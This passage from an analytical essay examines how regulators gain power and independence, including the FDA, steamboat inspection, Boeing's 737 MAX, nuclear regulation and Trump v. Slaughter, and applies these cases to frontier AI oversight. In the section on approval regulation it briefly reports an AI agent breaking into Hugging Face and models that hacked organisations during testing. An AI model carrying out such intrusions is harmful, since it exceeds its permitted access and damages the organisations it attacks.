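The law's main requirement, that companies show with substantial evidence that a drug was effective, came from the bill Kefauver had already written. It had little to do with thalidomide, which seemed to work well as a sedative. The new rules on clinical trials, including patients' informed consent, dealt more directly with Merrell's experiments. Even that summer, Congress would not pass the price controls Kefauver had started with, which Mintz thought the companies found far more repugnant than the safety rules.

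### How a reputation becomes power

Carpenter argues that a regulator's power depends heavily on what its "audiences" believe about it. The FDA's audiences include Congress, the courts, scientists, drug companies, patients and the wider public. They judge whether the agency makes the right decisions, has the expertise to make them, follows proper procedures and treats people decently. An agency can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the 1980s, many AIDS patients accepted that the FDA was scientifically careful but thought it was cruel to make dying people wait for drugs.

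Suppose a company thinks the FDA is wrong to demand a second trial, which would cost $50 million. It could complain to a senator or sue. If voters trust the agency, the senator risks appearing to endanger patients, and a judge who respects the agency's scientists will hesitate to overrule them, so the company will probably run the trial. If everybody thought the FDA was incompetent, its legal powers would be the same, but the company would have a much better chance of winning and so more reason to fight.

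Carpenter distinguishes three kinds of power that a reputation supports. Directive power is the ability to order a company to do something, such as recall a drug. Gatekeeping power is the ability to keep a product out of the market, and it affects companies years before they apply, because they design their research around what the gatekeeper will accept. Conceptual power is the ability to define the terms that everyone in the field uses. The 1962 law required evidence of effectiveness, but FDA officials largely settled what that meant by dividing clinical trials into phases and making randomised trials the normal standard of proof. In 1982 the biotechnology company Genentech ran a study without asking whether the FDA would accept the study's measure of success, and was shocked when the agency rejected the product.

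The theory also explains why Kelsey was so useful to the FDA after the 1962 law passed. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* that her refusal was the most vivid event in building the agency's reputation. But the argument is partly circular. In a 2007 draft of his introduction, Carpenter wrote that "power supports the agency's reputation, and reputation feeds the power". If each produces the other, it is hard to tell which came first by studying a successful agency. A better test is whether an agency loses power when its reputation falls.

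### Objections to Carpenter's account

Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about fifteen years, reviewed Carpenter's book in "Drug Kingpin" (*Issues in Science and Technology*). He admired the history but thought Carpenter had missed how badly the agency's incentives work. Officials can expect hearings, headlines and perhaps the end of their careers if they approve a harmful drug, but they rarely hear about it if they delay a good one.

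For example, suppose a drug would save 500 lives a year and kill 20 people through side effects. Delaying approval by a year would mean a net loss of 480 lives. But the families of the 20 could blame the drug and sue, while the families of the 500 would never learn that a drug could have helped. The FDA may therefore strengthen its reputation for protecting patients by making decisions that leave them worse off. This is a serious objection to how the FDA uses its power, though it does not refute Carpenter's explanation of how the agency got it.

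Economists have made a similar case against the 1962 law. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell from about 40 before the law to about 16 afterwards, and argued that patients lost more from this than they gained from avoiding useless drugs. Drug research also became less productive in Britain over the same period, so the law probably explains only part of the fall. The delays were also temporary. According to the *Asterisk* essay, the FDA has reviewed drugs faster than any other regulator in recent years.

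Another objection is that no amount of preparation would have been enough without the deaths. The history mostly supports this for the strongest provisions. Cavers expected some law to pass in the 1930s, but not one that made companies submit safety evidence before selling a drug, and Kefauver's bill had lost much of its force weeks before the *Post* story. This is compatible with Carpenter's claim that the deaths alone would not have produced these laws. His case is weakest if it is read as claiming that the FDA could have got them without the deaths.

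### What happened when the reputation fell

The share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61% in 2000 to 36% in 2006, according to the *Asterisk* essay. During those years, the agency reacted slowly to evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. Critics also suspected that the fees it collected from drug companies had made it too friendly to them.

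In 2007 Congress let the FDA order changes to drug labels and require new trials after approval, although on a simple version of Carpenter's theory the agency should have lost power after Vioxx. Miller cites such powers, along with large budget increases, as evidence that the FDA was getting stronger, while Carpenter thought that both its reputation and its power had "waned appreciably". The evidence on legal powers better supports Miller. The Vioxx case suggests that a disaster can bring a regulator new powers even when the regulator shares the blame, perhaps because legislators have no other body to give them to.

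Competence does not always restore a reputation either. The FDA authorised Covid-19 vaccines in record time, but its reputation then suffered one of its sharpest falls as opinion about the vaccines split along party lines. In 2025 the agency lost an estimated 15% of its staff under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a health secretary who openly distrusted it. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, said that "the FDA as we've known it is finished".

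The *New York Times* blamed years of the agency's own mistakes. The *Asterisk* essay instead blames a general collapse of trust in institutions and an administration with a low opinion of experts across the government. The second explanation better fits the breadth of the attack, but the two are compatible. Even drug companies worried about the cuts, but their support for the agency did not prevent the cuts.

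### When a disaster brings no law

Histories of regulation tend to start with a law and look for its cause, which makes disasters look more powerful than they are. Suppose a country has 50 disasters and passes four safety laws, each after a different disaster. Anyone who studies only the laws will find that a disaster preceded each one, even though 92% of the disasters led to no law. The true proportion of disasters that lead to laws is hard to estimate because nobody keeps an agreed list of events that might have produced a law but didn't.

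Many disasters have not led Congress to give regulators more power. When FDA chief Walter Campbell spoke about Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937, he listed other drugs that had killed or blinded people in recent years, including dinitrophenol and cinchophen. A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been before Congress for much of that time. Congress did not expand background checks on gun buyers after the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012, and it has not passed a law on frontier AI since the incidents of 2026.

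The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as a sudden and fairly rare harm that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. Such events were more likely to affect policy when an organised group was ready to use them. Scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation for earthquakes, while the equivalent lobby for hurricanes was much weaker. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a deadlock of more than a decade over who should pay for spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

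Birkland's definition helps explain why the elixir had an effect that dinitrophenol did not. Both drugs killed people while a bill was pending, but the elixir deaths came within weeks and from one manufacturer's product, whereas the harm from dinitrophenol was spread over years. The recall also made the case for a stronger law unusually clear, because the FDA had done its job well but had needed a technicality to do so. In the thalidomide case, the bill and the birth defects both existed by the spring of 1962, but there was not yet an American story that voters could follow.

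A disaster mainly adds urgency, though it may also add a specific provision that nobody had dared to propose. As Kingdon would expect, the 1962 bill was older than the scandal that revived it, and Congress finished it within about three months of Mintz's article. A legislator who has no bill drafted when a disaster happens will probably have to use someone else's, and the companies may be the only ones with a bill ready.

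Someone must also be able to identify the cause of the harm. In October 1937 the American Medical Association's laboratory identified the poison in the elixir soon after doctors in Oklahoma reported the first deaths. Thalidomide had been on sale in Germany for about five years before anyone connected it to the birth defects, and until then legislators had no product to blame.

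## How much staff, money and knowledge does a regulator need?

A disaster can lead to a law that nobody can carry out. Congress passed such a law for steamboats in 1838. The law that replaced it in 1852 worked much better, although owners still had the same reasons to cut corners.

In April 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Under a law Congress passed that summer, federal district judges appointed inspectors, who had to understand steamboats but could have no financial interest in building them. Few people met both conditions. The boat's owner paid the inspector $5 for each inspection, so a strict inspector could lose business to a more lenient one. The law required inspectors to make sure boilers were safe, but it did not define "safe" or prescribe a test.

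The US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to study steamboat boiler explosions by experiment. In 1836 the institute blamed causes such as excessive pressure, low water and bad construction, and drafted a law that included regular pressure tests. Congress ignored most of this advice. The historian John Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), estimated that steamboat explosions killed about 625 people between 1841 and 1848.

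Under the 1852 law, the president appointed nine supervising inspectors, who met every year to agree on common rules. Below them, each main port had one inspector for hulls and one for boilers. They all drew government salaries, and the owners' fees went to the Treasury. The boiler inspector tested each boiler by pumping in water at one and a half times its working pressure, so a boiler that would run at 100 pounds per square inch had to withstand 150. Inspectors also licensed pilots and engineers.

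Louis Hunter's *Steamboats on the Western Rivers* (1949) puts deaths from steamboat explosions on those rivers at roughly 1,150 in 1848–52 and 220 in 1854–58. The 1852 steamboat safety law probably did not cause the whole drop, because railways were taking traffic from the rivers and one bad explosion could add more than a hundred deaths to a five-year total. Local officials still enforced the law, and some of them were corrupt. In 1865 the *Sultana*, overloaded and with a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700 people. Six years later Congress put the inspectors under a central Steamboat Inspection Service.

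### What an approval regulator would need

Frontier AI models are harder to define and test than boilers. A boiler is a single object, and a pressure test gives a good idea of whether it will burst. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) set out the conditions that allow drug regulators to demand tests and veto a product, and asked whether frontier AI meets them.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI in 2026 |
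|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | A molecule that the law defines | Poorly met: developers keep updating models, and other companies modify them |
| Identifiable firm | One sponsor files each application | Mostly met for large developers, less so for companies that adapt their models |
| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, that trials can count | Poorly met: no large samples of the worst harms exist |
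| Observable testing | Companies register trials, and outside hospitals and scientists take part | Partly met: the EU can demand results, while US federal testing is voluntary |
| Observable development | Doctors and insurers would not recognise a secret drug | Partly met: big training runs need huge data centres, but later changes leave few traces |
| Manageable industry | A limited number of firms, with doctors controlling use | Few frontier developers, but no comparable profession controls use |

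In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell thought the conditions might not exist yet. The firms have since become easier to identify. New York requires large developers to register, and the European Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq. But monitoring is still patchy, and EU officials have admitted learning of some incidents from the press.

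The product to be regulated is as hard to define as it was in 2024. Soares reports that the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on two OpenAI models, so it is not obvious which product a regulator should have judged beforehand. Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers adjust their models almost weekly, and he suggests regulating the company instead of the model.

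How a regulator defines a new product greatly affects how many staff it needs. Suppose ten developers each release four major models a year, and six specialists need a month to evaluate each model. The regulator would need 240 person-months a year, or 20 full-time evaluators. If each developer's weekly updates also counted as new products and needed the same evaluation, it would need about 260 evaluators.

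Risk is even harder to assess. Researchers running drug trials can count cases of liver damage among thousands of patients, but nobody has a similar sample of AI catastrophes, and testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare such testing to the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Regulators can learn from such cases, but there are too few to estimate probabilities, and they reveal little about other dangers, such as biological weapons.

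Drug companies' incentive to cooperate with their regulator should transfer well to AI. They earn more from new products than from old ones, so they want a good relationship with the agency that will judge the next one. Frontier developers also depend on a steady stream of new models. A regulator's demands carry less force after approval. By 2013, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they owed the FDA for drugs approved in 2008.

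### Staff and money in 2026

The EU unit that evaluates general-purpose models had 36 staff when the EU's enforcement powers over those models began in August 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A Commission official told Dagens PS that the whole AI Office had about 145 staff. The outlet's article, *EU blir världens AI-polis*, added that supervising the most powerful models would probably take more than 150. Eight think tanks asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). AP reported that the office was adding 38 people, though some of them may already be among the 36.

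The British AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025. Congress allotted up to $10 million in 2024 to its American counterpart, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025, roughly 8,000 times that $10 million. The British and American bodies need developers' consent to test models before release, while the EU has binding powers, including the power to interview a company's staff.

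A regulator can spend less than this because testing a model costs far less than building one, but it has to compete for the same specialists. Dagens PS attributes the AI Office's slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales. In 2025 the British institute advertised research posts at up to about £145,000, while Anthropic offered between $315,000 and $560,000 for some of its research posts. Yet Ball, who is sceptical of government regulators, concedes that the British and American institutes had hired capable people. Some researchers will apparently accept lower pay to work in public service.

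A mature system of supervision can be much larger than the AI Office, as banking shows. Carpenter and Ezell cite a figure of more than 60,000 bank examiners in US government agencies. This is probably too high, because it comes from an official job category that also includes people who work for banks. But even a tenth of it would be more than forty times the AI Office's total staff.

### How dependence on a company becomes capture

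An agency with too few specialists has to rely on the companies it regulates. Suppose a developer has 200 safety researchers and the regulator has five. The developer offers its own test for whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the regulator adopts it because it cannot design a better one before the release. Other developers then build their models to pass this test. Two years later the official who knows the test best takes a job with the developer that wrote it, and her successor has never used another. The regulator now sees the danger largely as the developer does, even though nobody has paid a bribe.

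The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing in a similar way when it certified the 737 MAX. It had long let manufacturers' employees do some of its checking. According to a congressional investigation published in 2020, about 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. The FAA first handed Boeing 28 of the project's 87 certification plans. By November 2016, the total had grown to 91 and Boeing had 79 of them.

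Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing changed the software so that it could move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and key engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not know about the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In 2016, Boeing had surveyed its employees who acted for the FAA, and 39% of those who responded reported "undue pressure".

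Capture is only part of the explanation. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and a well-staffed agency can be deceived too. American airlines also became very safe during decades of delegation. Delegation became dangerous when the FAA no longer had enough people to check the delegated work. Congress shares the blame, since it passed a law encouraging more delegation weeks before the first crash. It tightened the rules in 2020.

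The FDA depends on companies for money as well as knowledge. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. Typical review times for new drugs fell from more than two years to about one. The fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's drug review programme. Every five years, before Congress renews the law, the agency negotiates its targets with the industry, which gives companies regular influence over how the FDA works.

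The evidence on whether funding the FDA through drug company fees harms patients is mixed. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than other drugs. FDA officials disputed the data. In 2005, Ernst Berndt and colleagues had found that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons did not rise significantly after the fees began. If Carpenter is right, the problem is the deadlines that came with the fees. A drug company has less power over the FDA than a steamboat owner had over his inspector, because the company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and no other American agency can approve the drug.

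### What AI companies do to influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* as a policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. A company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has therefore not captured them. The definition is hard to apply because the experts they interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

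Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most worked on American policy, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Wei showed them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two other members of the team then coded the transcripts independently.

Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. Influence over the media came up in 7, as did officials' deference to the status or technical expertise of people in the industry. One current or former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue "in the technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. Another expert complained that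 OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

Most of the experts who discussed the content of policy feared weak rules or none at all. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, the danger Stigler emphasised. Most also thought industry had not yet captured American AI policy.

The counts show which methods well-informed people noticed after seeing a list of possibilities, but they do not measure how much each method changed a law. The interviews also took place before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so they are better evidence about lobbying than about agency capture.

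*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, uses a broader definition of capture and counts 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. It does not claim to measure the extent of capture. One of its most common categories covers companies that break or stretch laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. This may be a serious problem, but a company can break a law without influencing the regulator.

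### When closeness helps

The sociologist Peter Evans argued that a state needs both close ties to companies and a capable, cohesive civil service. The ties give officials enough knowledge to guide an industry, and the civil service keeps those ties from leading to capture. His book *Embedded Autonomy* (1995) compared how South Korea, Brazil and India built up their computer industries. South Korea did best, and Evans credited officials who had won their posts in competitive examinations, expected long careers and were loyal to their ministries. They also had close ties to companies, which told them what was practical. His argument is a reason not to guard against capture by keeping regulators away from companies.

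The British institute had enough expertise and trust to test Claude Mythos Preview while the EU was still asking for access, but the institute cannot order a developer to change anything. The EU has that power but fewer specialists.

Evans's argument applies less well to restrictions. The officials he studied were mostly helping companies grow, so both sides gained from sharing information. A developer that expects its answers to lead to a recall has good reason to share less. Evans also found that successful companies came to need the state less, which weakened the officials' position. Frontier developers already need the state less because they have plenty of private investment.

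### Which remedies would work?

Mandatory access addresses this reluctance most directly, because a developer that refuses it breaks the law. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the EU's first requests to 24 August, five days earlier than Mondaq does. The requests asked developers about security and external evaluations, among other things. But a regulator still needs people who can judge the answers, and a company could comply by sending far more documents than 36 people can read.

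Fees could pay for those people. The FDA's experience suggests that the legislature should set the amount and the deadlines itself rather than let the agency negotiate them with the companies that pay. But fees alone won't solve the problem if civil service rules still limit the agency's salaries.

Secondments, in which companies or outside funders lend specialists to the government, bring in knowledge quickly but may also change policy. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that technical staff in congressional offices made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Industry funds some of these posts. The advice may still be good, since some extreme proposals are also badly designed, but it is safer for the government to pay specialists' salaries and keep them away from decisions about their former employers. Long bans on returning to the industry would reduce the risk further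 but deter many of the people the agency needs.

Ball thinks a central regulator would serve special interests even if it resisted the AI companies. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all stand to lose from AI, and they could lobby a single agency to slow it down. For example, a rule that a licensed professional must review a model's legal advice might protect lawyers' incomes more than their clients. This warning is reasonable for an agency with power over every use of AI, but less convincing for one that deals only with catastrophic risks, because lawyers gain little from testing models for biological weapons risks. Ball also admits that similar problems affect the regulation of almost any technology.

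His warning about money is stronger. Both parties support export controls on AI chips, yet Congress has left the bureau that enforces them, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, short of funds and with outdated computers. The department used the same bureau's export rules against Anthropic's models in June 2026. A government can therefore issue a drastic order without much capacity, but it will find it harder to check the facts first or design a narrower restriction.

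Ball proposes private bodies that the government would license and oversee. Developers could choose to join one, and those that met its standards would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies would compete, which Ball hopes would make them quicker and more inventive than a government monopoly. But competition can reward leniency, as it could among the steamboat inspectors of 1838. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the danger depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor.

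Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with a different system. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

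A law on AI auditors could copy this arrangement, but measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model is dangerous. Such a law would also need enough qualified auditors without ties to the developers. The steamboat law of 1838 had too few independent experts to draw on, because most people who understood boilers made their living from them.

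## Does a regulator need independence from politicians?

Paying auditors from a central pool protects them from the companies they check, but not from politicians. A president who dislikes a regulator's decisions may be able to dismiss its head, cut its budget or leave its top jobs empty. Formal independence means legal protection against such pressure, for example through fixed terms or limits on dismissal.

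Some agencies have bureaucratic autonomy, the practical ability to act on their own judgement, without any of these protections. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Carpenter compared three American departments between 1862 and 1928. Presidents could dismiss the heads of all three at will. Yet officials in the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture got Congress to adopt programmes they had largely designed themselves, such as parcel post, because farmers, reformers and members of both parties trusted them. The Interior Department lacked that trust and mostly failed to do the same. The FDA later earned similar freedom, although the president can also dismiss its commissioner at will.

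Martino Maggetti compared 16 western European regulators in 2007 and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. But a regulator's reputation offers little protection against a politician who does not care about it, as the FDA found in 2025. Formal independence is supposed to help in that situation.

### Why politicians might give up control

Suppose a rule requires a developer to spend $1 billion on securing its models within five years or pay a $1.5 billion fine. If the developer is sure the rule will last, it spends the money. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the next president will drop the rule, the expected fine is only $750 million, so it does better by waiting. An independent regulator that cut the chance of a reversal to 20% would raise the expected fine to $1.2 billion, and the developer would comply.

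In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described how a government can sincerely announce a policy and then gain by abandoning it once people have relied on it. Because people foresee this, they don't believe the announcement. A government that promises to hold back dangerous AI models will be tempted to let a popular one through before an election. Handing the decision to officials it cannot easily dismiss makes the promise more believable.

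The best-known evidence comes from central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no apparent loss of growth. Adam Posen replied that some countries had powerful financial industries that opposed inflation and may have produced both the independence and the low inflation. An AI regulator also lacks a target as clear as inflation, which is a single number that everybody can check.

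Evidence on other regulators is thinner. John Cubbin and Jon Stern studied electricity in 28 developing countries from 1980 to 2001. Countries with better-designed regulators, judged partly on autonomy from the ministry and funding from licence fees, had more generating capacity per person. This fits the theory, since investors fear that a government will hold down electricity prices once a power station is built. In the United States, B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman found in 1991 that all seven federal agencies they examined changed their behaviour in response to politicians. These included the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members had legal protection from dismissal at the time. Politicians influenced the agencies mainly through appointments.

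The usual argument against independence is that voters cannot remove the officials who govern them. If an independent commission bans a useful model by mistake, the president can blame the commission, and the commissioners never face an election. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein raised a more practical objection, that independence from politicians can make capture by companies more likely. On his account, a commission that keeps its distance from the president also loses the president's support. Once the public stops paying attention, the commission faces the industry alone and gradually comes to accept its views.

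Both arguments can be right about different decisions. Independence from politicians helps a regulator keep a commitment not to relax a safety standard for one favoured company. How much risk the public should accept in return for new medicines or cheaper software is a question of values, and elected politicians have a better claim to decide it.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Formal independence does little good if the agency must also promote the industry it regulates. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, with five members whom the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and told the AEC to both encourage and police the new industry.

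The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of power companies wanted to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's safety advisory committee said that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it would be safe. The AEC refused to publish the advice and granted the construction permit. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. In the early 1970s, tests on a small model in Idaho raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheated core. Public hearings that began in 1972 revealed that some of the AEC's own experts shared those doubts.

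Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate energy agency took over research and promotion. The people hardly changed, because the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC and AEC commissioner William Anders became its first chairman.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Nearly the same sequence had begun at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, but neither the manufacturer nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had made sure that other operators learned from it. President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, found that some of the "old promotional philosophy" of the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission,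 still influenced the agency. It also thought that five commissioners with equal standing managed the NRC badly. It recommended replacing them with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss at will, which would have reduced the NRC's formal independence. Carter kept the five commissioners but strengthened the chairman.

The split therefore removed the regulator's legal duty to help the industry grow, but did not by itself change habits or improve the flow of information. Its effect on safety is hard to isolate because the NRC never faced the reactor boom that the AEC had prepared for. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only a handful in 1975, mainly because electricity demand had slowed and building costs had risen.

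Politicians can also push a regulator back towards promoting its industry. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on licences within 18 months, and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners. The American body that tests AI is in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. Moving it would remove the conflict between testing AI and promoting business, but would not stop a president who wanted lenient tests.

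### Trump v. Slaughter

When Trump took office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. The Democratic chair, Lina Khan, soon resigned, and in March Trump fired the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the only grounds for removal the law had allowed since 1914. Slaughter sued, and a federal court ordered her reinstatement.

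The lower court relied on a precedent that also involved the FTC. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner who stood in the way of the New Deal. Humphrey sued for his pay and died before the case ended. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the justices unanimously sided with his estate. They reasoned that the FTC did not really exercise executive power, because its work was mostly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". Congress went on to create dozens of commissions with similar protections.

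On 29 June 2026, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices ruled for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, that officials who use this power act for him, and that he must therefore be able to dismiss them. Otherwise, Roberts argued, voters would not know whom to blame. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and Roberts counted all three as executive. His opinion overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

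He also denied that commissions had ever been independent of politics. He wrote that protecting officials from the president often just makes them more obedient to Congress, which controls their budgets and can call them to hearings. This fairly describes many agencies, but it does not explain why Congress and a long line of presidents should be barred from choosing that arrangement.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote in dissent that Congress had relied on the old rule for about 90 years and might never have given the commissions so much power without it. She argued that a president can now defeat a commission's other safeguards too, such as a requirement for members from both parties, by firing all his opponents. The FTC, for example, still has five seats and a limit of three per party, according to the law firm Weil. But Texas Public Radio's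 *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that only Republicans remained and that Trump had left the Democratic seats vacant.

Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given commissions the power to make rules and judge disputes, and the president now controls that power as well. To take it back, Congress would probably need enough votes to override his veto.

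The same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office, and she sued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), five justices upheld the governors' protection from dismissal without cause. They also held that Cook should have received notice and a chance to respond, but did not decide whether the allegation justified removing her. The majority reasoned that the Federal Reserve continues a tradition going back to the First Bank of the United States, whose directors the president did not control. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. A lawyers' summary, National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), describes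 the Federal Reserve's status as not definitively settled, but the Cook majority said plainly that the protection is constitutional.

The exception will not help an AI commission, because no founding-era body did anything similar. Courts have made few other exceptions so far. In October the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Gwynne Wilcox, whom Trump had removed from the National Labor Relations Board. She had described the board as a kind of appeals court, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026). The refusal set no precedent, but it left in place a lower court's ruling that Congress could not protect the board's members from removal.

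How much the decision changes is disputed. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, calls it a mistake with fairly small effects. Presidents could already choose the chair of most commissions, and the chair sets priorities. The heads of the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency were never protected from being fired by the president, and scientists at the FDA kept their freedom through custom. Wood and Waterman's findings support him on general policy, but his argument is weaker for individual cases. A president who could only appoint a chair might still lose a vote on whether to recall an ally's model. Now he can fire a commissioner before that vote, and the other commissioners will know he has that power.

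### What could still protect a federal AI regulator?

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced AI. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (2026), Wilf-Townsend concludes that the ruling prevents Congress from creating such a body, at least if independence means that the president cannot fire its members at will. Congress can still create a commission with several members and fixed terms, but giving it almost any power that would matter to a developer, such as writing binding rules or imposing fines, would let the president fire its members at will, because such powers count as executive.

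Congress could instead make it harder for the commission to act, though this would protect developers from a hostile president much better than it would protect the public from a lenient one. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a bare majority of votes, before an agency acts. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to recall a model, a president with three allies on it could not use them alone to punish a company he dislikes. But he could protect a company by firing the other two members, which would leave too few votes for any recall. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum when Trump fired one member, Gwynne Wilcox, in January 2025, and it could not decide cases for most of that year.

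**Civil service rules** protect the specialists who run the tests, because managers normally need a reason to dismiss them. The justices did not rule on these employees. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the law professor Gillian Metzger calling some of the majority's language "exceptionally broad", and the article said it could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, also expects new challenges to their protection. One had begun by August, when CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026) reported that an appeals court would consider the firing of two immigration judges. The protection also depends on the board that hears appeals, and National Law Review's *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders* (2026) warns that a president could now replace its members with loyalists.

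**Separate funding** protects an agency from Congress more than from the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so legislators cannot cut its funding through the annual budget. But in February 2025 its acting head, whom Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that he wanted no money for the next quarter. An AI regulator funded by developers' fees would have the same weakness if the president's appointee decided whether to spend them.

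**Judicial review** also survives. A developer can ask a court to overturn an order that lacks legal authority or adequate reasons, no matter who was behind it. Wilf-Townsend notes that a federal court blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. But Congress has exempted export controls, the tool used in the June letter, from most ordinary court review of agency decisions. Courts also help much less when a regulator does nothing, because judges rarely force an agency to bring a case.

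The president cannot fire state regulators, such as New York's attorney general or the staff of its AI office, because *Slaughter* concerns only federal officials. State regulators still answer to state politicians, but a company would have to win over several governments at once to escape all of them. Congress could remove this protection by replacing state law with federal law (preemption).

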